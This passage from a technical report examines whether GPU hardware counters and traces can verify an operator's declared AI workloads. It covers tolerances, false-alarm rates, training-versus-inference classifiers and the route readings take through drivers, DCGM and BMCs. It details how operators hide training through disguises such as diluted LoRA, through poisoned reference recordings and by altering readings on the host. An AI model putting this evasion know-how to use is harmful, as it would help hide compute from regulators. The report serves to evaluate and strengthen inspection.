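| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

The correction removes nearly all the error for 16-bit and 8-bit work on the H100. On the GB200, the corrected estimates are still about 1 point too low. Pedersen and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of sampling the counters 10,000 times a second.

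Counts for individual SMs also look reliable. Wang and colleagues wrote a test kernel that kept some SMs busy longer than others and recorded how long each one worked. On the H20, another Hopper GPU, the hardware counters' active-cycle figures had a median error of 0.0% and a maximum error of 0.2%.

Errors can be far larger when software combines accurate counts in a misleading way. Wassermann and colleagues compared GPM readings with Nsight Compute for several scientific programs on an H100. SM activity differed by 28 percentage points on average and occupancy by 9, mainly because of the slower idle clock described earlier. Correcting for the clock reduced the differences to 2.3 and 1 points.

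Whole training jobs are harder to match. Pedersen and colleagues compared counter-based figures for 608 jobs with the training software's own figures. The average gap was more than 12 points for jobs on 16 GPUs, but less than 5 points for every group of jobs on 768 or more. The gaps for the 48 jobs on 16 GPUs were all fairly similar, which suggests a shared cause rather than random noise. On a 6,144-GPU run of about 30 days, the two figures agreed to within 1 point on average.

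### Timing, lost readings and profilers

The trace and the counter readings may not use the same clock. Suppose tensor activity suddenly drops from 80% to 5%, and the clocks are a tenth of a second apart. The one-second reading that contains the drop will be off by 7.5 percentage points, but the hourly average will hardly change.

Longer delays can distort even hourly averages. Wassermann and colleagues found that nvidia-smi reported GPM readings one interval late. With an interval of 90 seconds, data transfers that should have appeared at 17:19:36 appeared at 17:21:07. An inspector who didn't know this would include 90 seconds from the previous hour in each hourly average. At the activity levels above, that could shift the average by 1.9 points. A short burst of known work at an agreed time would reveal the delay.

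Missing readings are a more serious problem because they could conceal a burst of activity. If 5% of an hour's readings are missing and the rest average 40%, the true average could be as high as 43%. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) looks for gaps by counting how many readings arrive each second, since a constant count indicates that nothing is missing. The count from nvidia-smi was 16 or fewer in a quarter of the seconds and 32 or more in another quarter. Both figures are multiples of eight, so perhaps whole servers joined or left the record. An inspector would need to know which servers were absent and why. The running totals on newer GPUs avoid most of this uncertainty.

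Some gaps are caused by tracing. According to NVIDIA, pausing DCGM so that a profiler can use the counters affects every GPU which that DCGM instance monitors, so tracing one GPU can leave gaps in the readings for the others. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which the PyTorch profiler can produce an empty file with no error message if it and Nsight Systems both try to record the same process.

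Profiling also slows the work, especially when kernels are short. *Argus* (2026) found that recording events inside a kernel on an H100 added 10.5% to the run time of a kernel that normally took 21.8 microseconds, but only 0.25% to one that took 544. Recording only when each kernel starts and ends should add less. If tracing did lengthen decode by 10%, tensor activity of 15% would fall to about 13.6%. The trace and the counters would still agree, since both include the delay, but neither would represent an hour in which the profiler was off.

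### Choosing a tolerance

For each GPU and each hour, the inspector can now subtract the tensor activity that the trace implies from the measured activity and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. With 10,000 GPUs, that makes 240,000 checks a day.

Suppose the operator is honest and the differences are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This distribution is optimistic for real jobs. The table shows how many false alarms the inspector should expect.

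| Tolerance | Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms per day | False alarms in 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 2.3% | 5,460 | 491,000 |
| 3 points | 0.13% | 324 | 29,200 |
| 4 points | 0.003% | 8 | 684 |
| 5 points | 0.00003% | 0.07 | 6 |

The table counts only readings that are too high, which could indicate hidden work. Readings that are too low also matter, because the trace may list serving work that never took place. Checking for both would double the number of false alarms.

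The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how much cheating there is. Suppose 80 GPUs each hide enough work to trigger an alarm every hour, for a total of 1,920 alarms a day. With a tolerance of 3 points, about 86% of all alarms are genuine, but with 2 points, only 26% are. If just eight GPUs hide work, only 37% of alarms are genuine at 3 points. A single alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof that the operator cheated.

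Averaging over a longer period helps detect small, steady discrepancies. If the hourly errors are independent, the standard deviation of a daily average is only about 0.2 points. A tolerance of 1 point would then produce about one false alarm a year across the cluster, and would almost certainly catch a GPU that did 2 points of hidden work all day. But 20 points of hidden work in a single hour would raise the daily average by only 0.8 points and pass the daily test. The inspector should therefore test hourly values as well as daily averages, using a wider tolerance for the hourly test.

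Large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. In the comparison of 608 training jobs, 6.7% of the gaps exceeded 20 points, while a normal distribution with the same average gap would have only about 1% that large. Many of the largest gaps came from miscounts by the training software, and an inspector could make similar mistakes.

Real errors aren't always independent, either. If the inspector miscalculates the padding for one common kernel, every GPU that runs it may trigger alarms hour after hour. Repeated alarms rule out random noise, but they could come from either a systematic error or hidden work.

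### Re-running part of the declared work

To tell error from evidence, the inspector can run some of the declared work on a trusted machine and see what readings it produces. Kimpson's check on electric current uses a similar reference.

The inspector should pick a segment at random after the operator has handed over the trace, so that the operator can't prepare that segment in advance. The trusted machine needs the same GPU model and software versions, because NVIDIA's library chooses among kernels with different amounts of padding. It also needs the AI model and inputs that reproduce the same batches. For many AI models, dummy text of the right length would work and protect users' privacy. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the text determines which parts of the model run, so dummy text could change the readings.

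Before running the segment, the inspector can test the monitoring software with NVIDIA's dcgmproftester, which generates a known load for a chosen counter. The inspector can then run the segment several times to see how much the readings vary by chance. If the trusted machine consistently gives 42% where the inspector calculated 40%, the calculation is probably 2 points too low, and the inspector can correct it for similar work. If the operator's reading was 47%, the correction explains 2 points of the 7-point mismatch and leaves 5 unexplained.

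The trusted GPU may run cooler and at a higher clock speed than the operator's. Comparing tensor cycles rather than percentages removes most of the resulting mismatch.

The inspector should also collect the readings with the same tool the operator used. Nsight Compute holds the GPU's clock well below its normal speed, and *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) warns that this can change which part of the chip appears to limit a program.

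Re-running can catch discrepancies too small for the ordinary test, but only in the segments the inspector selects. If 5% of segments contain such a discrepancy, 59 random selections give a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the inspector needs about 3,000 selections for the same chance. Re-running that many segments would still use only a tiny fraction of the 21.6 million GPU-hours that 10,000 GPUs supply in 90 days.

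A match doesn't prove that the declared work took place. If the operator trained a model but declared a prefill workload that produces the same readings, the trusted machine will run the prefill and reproduce those readings.

### What a 5% tolerance concedes

Suppose the inspector allows 5% of the tensor work on 10,000 H100s to go unexplained. The figure is only illustrative, and no agreement or standard prescribes it. If the GPUs average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the unexplained work over 90 days could reach

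10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 0.05 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

For comparison, Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 300 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that run needed at most about 1.4 × 10²² operations. The 5% allowance would cover more than 100 such runs, or the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on about 3.7 trillion tokens. But it is only 1.5% of the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which an operator would need about 16 years to reach within the allowance.

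At 40% utilisation, 5% of the work is 2 percentage points, not 5. In the example above, allowing a mismatch of only 2 points would cause 5,460 false alarms a day. If the inspector allowed 5 points to keep false alarms rare, the operator could hide 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

It also matters whether the tolerance applies to each GPU or only to the cluster as a whole. With only a cluster-wide limit, the operator could set aside 500 GPUs for training, run them at the same 40% as the others, and leave them out of the trace. A limit on each GPU would expose them at once. To avoid this, the operator would have to spread the training over all 10,000 GPUs, using the equivalent of about 29 minutes a day at full speed on each. This would be much harder to organise, because large training jobs need many GPUs to work in step.

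Over 90 days, random errors almost entirely cancel because some are positive and some negative, while hidden work always adds to the reading. In principle, the inspector could therefore set a far lower limit on the total than on any single hour. But systematic errors don't cancel. For this cluster, an error of 0.1 percentage points in every reading amounts to 7.7 × 10²² operations, or about five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. An uncorrected 1-point error, like the one Pedersen and colleagues found on the GB200, would amount to more than 50 runs.

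## Experiments in recognising workloads from counters

In most published experiments on GPU readings, researchers record GPUs running known workloads, train a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) on the recordings, and count how often it labels new recordings correctly. The best classifiers are right well over 90% of the time. Few experiments have tested the different task an inspector faces, which is checking a claimed trace against the readings.

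### Naming a neural network

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labelled records from a working cluster of NVIDIA V100s and invited other researchers to beat their scores. They ran 3,430 training jobs with 26 neural network variants, which produced more than 17,000 GPU records because many jobs used several GPUs. Each record holds seven readings, taken about nine times a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, memory free, two temperatures and power.

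The task is to name the variant from one minute of readings. The best classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and was right 93.0% of the time for a minute from the middle of a job. Always guessing the most common variant would be right for about 7% of jobs. The forest used only 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how pairs of readings moved together, instead of the full record of 3,780 values. No method did better than 83.2% on the first minute of a job, perhaps because most jobs start by loading data similarly.

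Nine of the variants were versions of one image-processing network, U-Net, and made up about 40% of the jobs. The forest couldn't have reached 93% without telling most of them apart, so even coarse readings contain some information about a network's size. The test may have been easier than it looks, because Tang and colleagues don't say whether records from one multi-GPU job could appear in both the training and the test data. Every labelled job was a training run, so the results don't show whether the readings can separate training from inference.

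### Training or inference

Rahman and Tajdari trained a random forest to recognise whether a GPU was running a training workload. It used nine readings that NVML supplies once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic but not tensor activity or NVLink traffic. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. The forest labelled 30-second windows as training or not with 98.2% accuracy, while always answering "training" would be right for 62% of the runs.

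Rahman and Tajdari also left each GPU model in turn out of the training data and tested the forest on it. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for every model. But when a forest was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%.

Gargiulo and Kulp used electric current instead. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their forest classifier first separates AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on language models it had not been trained on, whereas always answering "training" would be right for 55% of the recordings. The probe took 10 million samples a second. Reducing that rate 256-fold made little difference, but the reduced rate is still thousands of times faster than DCGM's.

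| Study | Question | Signals | Accuracy | Always guessing the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tang and colleagues | Which of 26 networks? | Seven GPU readings | 93.0% | 7% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not? | Nine GPU readings | 98.2% | 62% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI? | Supply current | 97% | 55% |

Rahman and Tajdari's forest recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other windows as training. At those rates, if only 1% of the windows in a data centre contained training, about three-quarters of the flagged windows would be false alarms.

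The recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp also make training easier to detect, because every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update, which they found to be the clearest sign of training. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s, updates were at least 26.5 seconds apart, so fewer than 20% of five-second recordings would contain one.

### When the operator wants to be misclassified

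An operator who wants to hide a workload can change it to look like a different one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an unsolved problem and mentions adding noise to a job's hardware use or splitting the job between cloud providers. Both training-inference studies also tested disguises.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises for training runs and retraining the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained only on ordinary work did badly on disguised runs. In the second round, for example, it detected between 0% and 91% of the runs that imitated cryptocurrency mining or used very little memory, depending on the disguise. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every run that used that disguise.

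An inspector should care more about disguises that nobody has seen before. To estimate how well the classifier would do on these, Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on all the families except one and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's internals. The worst result was 43%, for LoRA training diluted with inference by someone who had that knowledge. They describe such an operator as a disaster scenario for the regulator. But they have released their classifier, and an operator could also build a similar one from its own labelled runs, so an inspector shouldn't rely on keeping the classifier's internals secret.

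Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to NVLink traffic. Their nine readings don't include that traffic, so the classifier must have picked up its indirect effects. Using the NVLink counters directly might work better.

Diluted LoRA was also the hardest to detect of the four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested. The original classifier detected it 30–74% of the time, and retraining on the other three disguises raised this to 48–88%. They then added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during an optimizer update, and detection rose to at least 98%. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the 98% figure doesn't show how well the method would work on a new one. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning.

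Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy gives the inspector a lasting advantage, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference. But the inspector can use this difference only with a reliable count of tokens.

A classifier can also fail on honest work that is new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp published two classifiers, one trained only on ordinary work and the other also on disguised training. Kimpson tested both on new recordings from the same model of GPU, including three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The second classifier detected all three hidden runs, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prefill as training. The first mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Kimpson's measuring equipment was set up differently, which may account for some of this. An inspector could not have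 told from the 97% accuracy which of the two failures to expect.

### What counters reveal about a network's structure

Security researchers have learned far more from GPUs than a label such as "training". In a side-channel attack, an outsider works out a secret from the by-products of a computation, such as its timing or its effect on the counters. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called Leaky DNN, which recovers the types and order of a neural network's layers from a GPU shared by several users. Another survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), reports that the attack got this information from performance counters. It also describes earlier work that used counters, or only readings of memory use, to identify the websites someone was visiting.

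Many attacks of this kind need a detailed record of events over time. *InferNet* (2023) describes such records as fragile and uses aggregate GPU profiles instead, which suggests that totals can also reveal structure. Links between GPUs are another possible source of information, since NVIDIA has a counter for the bytes a GPU receives over all its NVLinks (*NVBleed*, 2025).

These studies are indirect evidence that an inspector could use detailed counters to expose a false claim about a model's architecture. They also give operators a reason to restrict access to those counters. But the program under attack wasn't disguised as a different one, and the attackers had more detailed data than DCGM's averages.

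### The dispute over malware

Security researchers have disagreed for years about whether CPU counters can reveal malicious software. In *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Foreman (2018) was optimistic and judged that the counters add little overhead and are hard for attackers to sabotage. But in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on nearly 2,000 programs and found that the counters couldn't reliably separate malicious programs from harmless ones. In one test, they built ransomware into the text editor Notepad++, and the classifiers failed to detect it.

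In the review described above, Das and colleagues added that most studies in the field had ignored errors in the counts. Other researchers have kept working on detecting malware from counters. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) cites a theoretical study of these detectors and a paper on making them resist evasion, alongside the sceptical work.

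Detecting training is easier than detecting malware in one respect. A program is malicious because of its purpose, and ransomware may encrypt files the same way backup software does. Training usually involves particular computations, such as backward passes, whatever its purpose. The Notepad++ test is still worrying, because a small LoRA job on a busy server is also a small amount of forbidden work mixed in with a lot of permitted work.

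### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers. NVIDIA released a consumer card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. It later released other cards with the limiter. The limiter worked for a little over a year, though it became less effective over that time.

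NVIDIA wrote the card's driver and firmware, an advantage that an inspector would lack, and it had to recognise only one well-known algorithm. But the miners owned the cards, could experiment for as long as they liked, and earned more money with every improvement. An operator who wants to hide training would be in a similar position. Inspection would be easier in one respect, because an inspector can take weeks over a suspicious reading and ask the operator to explain it, whereas the limiter had to act immediately and without slowing down games.

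Detecting mining after the fact may be more practical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, who used performance counters to find covert mining. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could avoid detection by restricting their programs, but would lose some profit.

### Testing a claim

An inspector with a trace has to decide whether a particular account of the work is true, whereas a classifier picks the best label from a list. Suppose an operator declares that a server ran a 70-billion-parameter model for 64 users, when it really ran a smaller model for 200. Both are inference, so even a perfect classifier would not expose the false claim. It would also miss an operator who declared a permitted training run and then trained for twice as long. A classifier can also make a true account look false, as when Kimpson's test labelled honest prefill as training.

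An accuracy of 98% at separating training from inference is little help in estimating how often a false trace would pass, because researchers choose the workloads in a classifier's test. A dishonest operator would choose the false trace, possibly from a huge number that fit the readings.

Wave comes closer to testing a claim, although the claim is a single number, the model's size. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 Nsight Compute counters for each kernel. Its published code, from sept-usc, also tests claims about a model's maximum size, with the claimed maximum set 25% above or below the true size. The data for this test include 13 cases in which the operator split some of the model's matrix multiplications into smaller ones to disguise its size. The splits were random or covered every layer, so they don't show how well an operator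 could disguise the size by tailoring the splits to the test.

The work closest to checking individual kernels comes from computer security. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) records the counters while a trusted program runs, then compares later runs with that reference one kernel at a time. Short marker programs before and after each kernel show where it begins and ends, so delays in one part of the program don't disturb the comparison elsewhere. In tests on two NVIDIA GPUs with four kinds of attack, the method detected up to 100% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as 0% under controlled conditions.

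But Almusaddar and colleagues were defending an honest operator from an outsider without special access rights, and they assumed that nobody could tamper with the counters. In a data centre under inspection, the operator would insert the markers, and a dishonest operator could leave them out of hidden work or put them around a different kernel from the one in the trace.

Kimpson's check on electric current involves a dishonest operator, who declares that a GPU does only decode, prefill and idling but may secretly use it to train a model. The inspector records the declared work in advance and fits a detector that scores how unusual each new five-second window is compared with those recordings. Fitting the detector requires no examples of training. An alarm goes off when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

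Kimpson tested the check on an H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings and five kinds of disguise. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within 3 seconds. It raised no false alarms during decode, but the test included less than half an hour of decode, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The check was also in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared.

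The check's weak point is its recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the check raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which an inspector would soon notice. Including training in the recordings was more dangerous. Adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training, without causing any alarms on declared work. Testing the alarm with openly declared training would not have exposed the problem, because the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

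The test was small, with a single GPU and a language model of 168 million parameters. It didn't include diluted LoRA, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the check. The declaration named only types of work, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a false number of users or a false model size.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole data centre by looking for the regular rhythm of training steps in its power draw. According to Kimpson, this method can detect training hidden in workloads declared as inference. The power traces are simulated, so the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre.

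An inspector could test a claim that a GPU is idle without reading its counters. Monfared and colleagues propose sending the GPU a task, such as multiplying two large random matrices, at an unpredictable time and checking both the answer and how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should be late. They present this as a rough indicator of use rather than proof. An operator might be able to pause the hidden work when a task arrives.

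No published experiment appears to have tested the cross-check on a kernel-by-kernel trace that a dishonest operator wrote to fit the GPU counter readings. The cross-check's error rate is therefore unknown, even when the readings are genuine.

Researchers could measure how often false traces pass by having one team train models in secret and write false traces to match the counters, while another team tries to tell those traces from honest ones. If the second team caught all of 300 independent false traces, the researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such traces would pass. That figure would apply only to operators no more skilled than the first team, and the researchers would also have to report how many honest traces the second team rejected.

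## Who controls a reading between the chip and the inspector

Every bound and error rate so far assumes that the inspector has the true counter readings. Hardware counters are reputed to be harder to falsify than software logs, but whether they are depends on what happens to a reading after the chip makes the count.

### The route of a tensor-activity reading

If an H100's clock runs at 1,500 MHz, each SM goes through 1.5 billion cycles in one second. If the tensor cores are busy for 40% of that second, the counting circuits register tensor activity in an average of 600 million cycles per SM. Nobody can rewire those circuits after the chip leaves the factory, but software chooses which events they count, as DCGM's multiplexing shows.

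The GPU's firmware comes next. NVIDIA writes and signs it, and the GPU checks the signature before running it, so the operator can choose among signed versions but can't normally substitute its own firmware. Since 2018, NVIDIA's chips have included a small processor that can take over some of the driver's tasks, and this processor also runs signed firmware. The division of counter-reading work between firmware and driver probably varies with the GPU and the interface.

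The kernel driver is the part of the host's operating system that controls the GPU. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, and its Blackwell GPUs work only with this open version. An administrator can therefore compile and load a modified driver. Linux can block drivers that lack a trusted signature, but the machine's owner decides which signatures to accept.

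NVML and DCGM sit above the driver. With GPM, the NVML library turns two samples of the counters into a percentage, so the 40% figure is computed on the host. None of the functions that NVIDIA lists for this interface returns a signature with the samples. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to its monitoring agent, shows the driver, NVML, DCGM's background program and the agent in a chain on one server. On clusters that run Kubernetes, a system for managing software in containers, the agent may instead fetch its readings from DCGM over the cluster's network.

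An exporter then turns the reading into a line of text with a name, a label for the GPU and a number. The pipeline Omnia describes uses NVIDIA's DCGM exporter and saves the results in VictoriaMetrics, a database for measurements over time. Finally, the inspector receives a file or permission to search the database.

| Step | Who writes the code | Who can change it | What a signature may cover |
|---|---|---|---|
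| Counting circuit | NVIDIA designs the circuit | Nobody, after manufacture | Nothing |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The firmware, which the GPU checks |
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA | Operator | The driver, if the operator enforces the check |
| NVML and DCGM | NVIDIA | Operator | The downloaded software |
| Exporter | NVIDIA or another developer | Operator | The downloaded software |
| Database | Usually another developer | Operator | The downloaded software |
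| Inspector's copy | Operator prepares the file or query access | Operator, until the handover | Nothing, unless the operator signs it |

None of these signatures covers the reading itself. The signature on a downloaded copy of DCGM shows the operator that the software came from NVIDIA, but it doesn't show an inspector that the operator ran that copy or left its output unaltered. Similarly, encrypting the connection between two servers keeps outsiders from altering a reading in transit but doesn't stop the sender from altering it first.

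Encryption doesn't stop an operator from deleting a file either. According to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview* for DCGM, the tool's hardware tests produce an encrypted log that only NVIDIA can read. DCGM saves the log on the host, where an administrator could still delete it.

A reading can also fail to arrive without anyone changing it. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the same monitoring agent, gives an example configuration in which a database collects the agent's latest values every 60 seconds. If each value covered only one second, the database would miss 59 seconds out of every 60. An inspector therefore needs to know the settings at every step as well as the final numbers.

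The link between a reading and a job is even weaker. DCGM can collect statistics for a whole job, but for jobs that start many processes, the user has to name the job and tell DCGM when it starts and stops. An operator could attach the name "serving" to any period of activity. Even if the numbers were genuine, the inspector would have to rely on the operator's label to know which job they describe.

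### The route of a log entry

A trace entry combines information from several sources. In the first example, the trace lists the prefill multiplication as "matmul_fp16", with its matrix shapes and a duration of 550 microseconds. PyTorch's profiler gets kernel times from NVIDIA's CUPTI library, which gets them from the GPU through the driver. The duration therefore starts as a hardware measurement, much like a counter reading.

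The kernel's name comes from the program that launched it, and whoever compiles the kernel can choose that name. The matrix shapes come from PyTorch on the host. The profiler combines all this into the JSON file that the operator gives the inspector. PyTorch's developers write the profiler, but it is open source, so the operator can change it. By default, the profiler does not sign the file.

Higher-level logs have even less connection to the hardware. A serving program may log that it answered a 4,096-token prompt, and a training program may log that it finished step 1,200. Each program's code determines what it logs, and the operator often controls that code. The GPU doesn't record prompts or training steps, so an inspector has no hardware record of them to compare with these log entries.

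At the start, a counter reading has fewer places where false information could enter than a software trace does, because NVIDIA defines what the counter measures and the operator doesn't choose its name or describe the work. But from the driver onwards, counter readings and kernel durations both pass through software that the same administrator controls.

### The argument for trusting counters

The case that counters are harder to falsify than logs rests on four premises:

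1. The chip makes the count in silicon.
2. The firmware that reads the count carries NVIDIA's signature.
3. The operator can't alter signed firmware.
4. The reading reaches the inspector unchanged.

If all four were true, the operator could change a reading only by making the GPU do different work. The limits calculated in earlier sections would then apply to an invented trace.

The chip counts events in hardware, and tests of the tensor counter show that it is usually accurate. The reading is therefore not merely an estimate by the software under inspection. But software still selects the event, sets the interval and divides the count to produce the reading.

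The relevant firmware is probably signed on recent data-centre GPUs. But if the host's driver reads a counter directly, or asks the firmware for it and passes the answer on, the signed part of the route ends at the edge of the GPU. Confirming that the firmware is genuine would then give the inspector little assurance about the number the driver supplies.

Operators usually can't alter signed firmware, but there are exceptions. A flaw in the signature check could let altered firmware run. An old version may have a known weakness and still carry a valid signature, so an inspector should check the version as well as the signature. Signing keys can also leak, and anyone with a leaked firmware key could sign altered firmware. In 2022, hackers stole two code-signing certificates from NVIDIA, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software for Windows, though those certificates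 were not keys for GPU firmware.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that code behaves as its maker intended. The limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060 relied on a check between the driver, the chip and the firmware. In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. With that driver, miners didn't need to forge a signature or modify the firmware.

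The argument's last premise fails for ordinary DCGM data. Even if the circuit, the firmware and every signature are sound, the reading passes through a driver, two pieces of monitoring software, an exporter and a database that the operator administers. An inspector who receives only the final number can't tell whether it matches the one that left the chip. These readings are therefore no more secure against the operator than the trace is, though they may be more secure against someone who can edit only the trace.

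This difference matters when the suspected cheat is not the operator. Suppose one of the operator's research teams hides a training job from the company's compliance staff. The team can rewrite its program's logs, but if it has no administrator rights, it can't rewrite a DCGM database that another department runs, so the readings are useful evidence even without a signature.

Cloud customers may have more control over the readings than such a team. A cloud company often gives a customer a virtual machine with direct access to a GPU, and the NVIDIA driver and DCGM run inside that machine. The customer, rather than the cloud company, therefore controls the first software to handle the readings. A cloud company that wants to check on its customers needs to collect readings without going through their virtual machines.

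### Reading the GPU through its management controller

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Administrators use it to monitor and restart the server, even when the main operating system has crashed. Redfish is the usual modern interface to a BMC. A program sends the BMC a web request and receives a structured reply. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the Distributed Management Task Force, an industry body, developed the standard. The document also describes how one of NVIDIA's programs uses Redfish to collect performance readings and set power limits on systems with H100, H200, B200 and GB200 chips.

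Engineers call these readings out-of-band telemetry because they don't pass through the host's operating system. The baseboard that carries the GPUs can have its own management controller, separate from the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). A tensor reading might then go from the counting circuit through the GPU's firmware, the GPU baseboard's controller and the server's BMC to the network. It would bypass the kernel driver, NVML and DCGM.

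This route can carry nearly all the readings that the cross-check needs. In its manual for managing the DGX GB200, NVIDIA lists these measurements among those that may be available through Redfish:

| Reading | Related entries in the Redfish list |
|---|---|
| Tensor activity | One overall figure, plus separate figures for half-precision, integer and double-precision work |
| SM use | Activity, occupancy and "utilization" |
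| Main memory | Share of bandwidth and share of capacity in use |
| NVLink | Data sent and received, for the whole GPU and for individual links |
| PCIe | Data sent and received |
| Running totals | Time for which SMs were in use and time for which a program was using the GPU |

The manual warns that the selection can change with the hardware and especially with the firmware, so an inspector can't assume that every GB200 system will supply all of these. Many entries have no description. The list includes both "SM activity" and "SM utilization" without explaining the difference. It also has an entry for SM utilization on the CPU, which has no SMs. Before using a Redfish figure in a calculation, an inspector would have to run a known workload to find out what it measures.

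Some other entries in the manual could help check the record itself. The manual lists events for several kinds of GPU reset, which might explain why a running total suddenly dropped to zero. It also lists a chassis-intrusion sensor and the energy each power supply has delivered over its lifetime. A power supply is separate from the GPU, so its energy total offers a rough comparison that doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware.

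An inspector could also compare the two routes. Suppose DCGM reports tensor activity of 5% for an hour, but the BMC reports 40%. Once the inspector has ruled out differing definitions and delayed records, the mismatch would suggest that something went wrong on one route. If both report 40%, an error or alteration confined to the host becomes less likely. Agreement is weaker evidence if the operator gathered both sets of readings on the same server before handing them over. Both routes also start at the same chip, so a fault in the GPU's firmware could affect both readings.

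### Who administers the controller

The operator normally holds the BMC's administrator password. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a guide for the DGX B300, gives a command that uses BMC credentials to update the firmware of the whole GPU tray, so the account that reads measurements may also be able to change the equipment that produces them. The firmware still needs a valid signature. A separate read-only account, which the Redfish standard allows, would be better for an inspector, but the operator could close it or cut off the network.

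If the operator's management software queries the BMC and saves the answers, the readings end up in a database that the operator can edit, just as DCGM readings do. An inspector who queries the BMC directly avoids the database, but has to confirm that the reply comes from the right BMC, usually by checking a digital certificate. NVIDIA's example command for the DGX B300 uses an option that skips this check. That may be reasonable for an administrator on a private network, but an inspector shouldn't use that option.

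The BMC's software may come from several companies. Replies from the DGX B300 contain a section labelled "Ami", which suggests that its BMC uses software from AMI, a company that supplies many server makers. Cisco's September 2026 guide to one of its servers lists BMC firmware under the Cisco name, with a version number separate from the NVIDIA driver's. An inspector of a mixed cluster would have to assess each maker's firmware and might find different readings on each.

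A common standard could reduce this work. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* notes that how administrators manage accelerators has varied widely between vendors, and sets out a shared framework for single cards and baseboards with several accelerators. Its stated purpose is to make new designs quicker to deploy. It would also help an inspector, although readings in a common format can still be false.

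BMCs have a poor security record. They have extensive control over a server, and administrators often update them less promptly than the main operating system. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, to its list of flaws known to be under attack. The flaw let attackers bypass the login on the Redfish interface. The "Ami" label doesn't show that this flaw affected the DGX B300.

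Most such flaws matter because they let an outsider gain the control an operator already has. They could still complicate an inspection, because an outsider who broke into a BMC might corrupt an honest operator's readings, and a dishonest operator might blame an intruder for a mismatch it caused itself. A flaw that let someone run unsigned BMC firmware would be more serious, because the operator could then rewrite one of the few parts of the route it can't otherwise freely change.

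NVIDIA's designs include some protection against altered firmware. The GB200 manual lists health readings for "roots of trust" attached to the BMCs, CPUs, GPUs and other parts. A root of trust is a chip or circuit that checks firmware before the device uses it. It can help show that a BMC started with approved code, but that doesn't mean the readings the BMC sends out are signed.

### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

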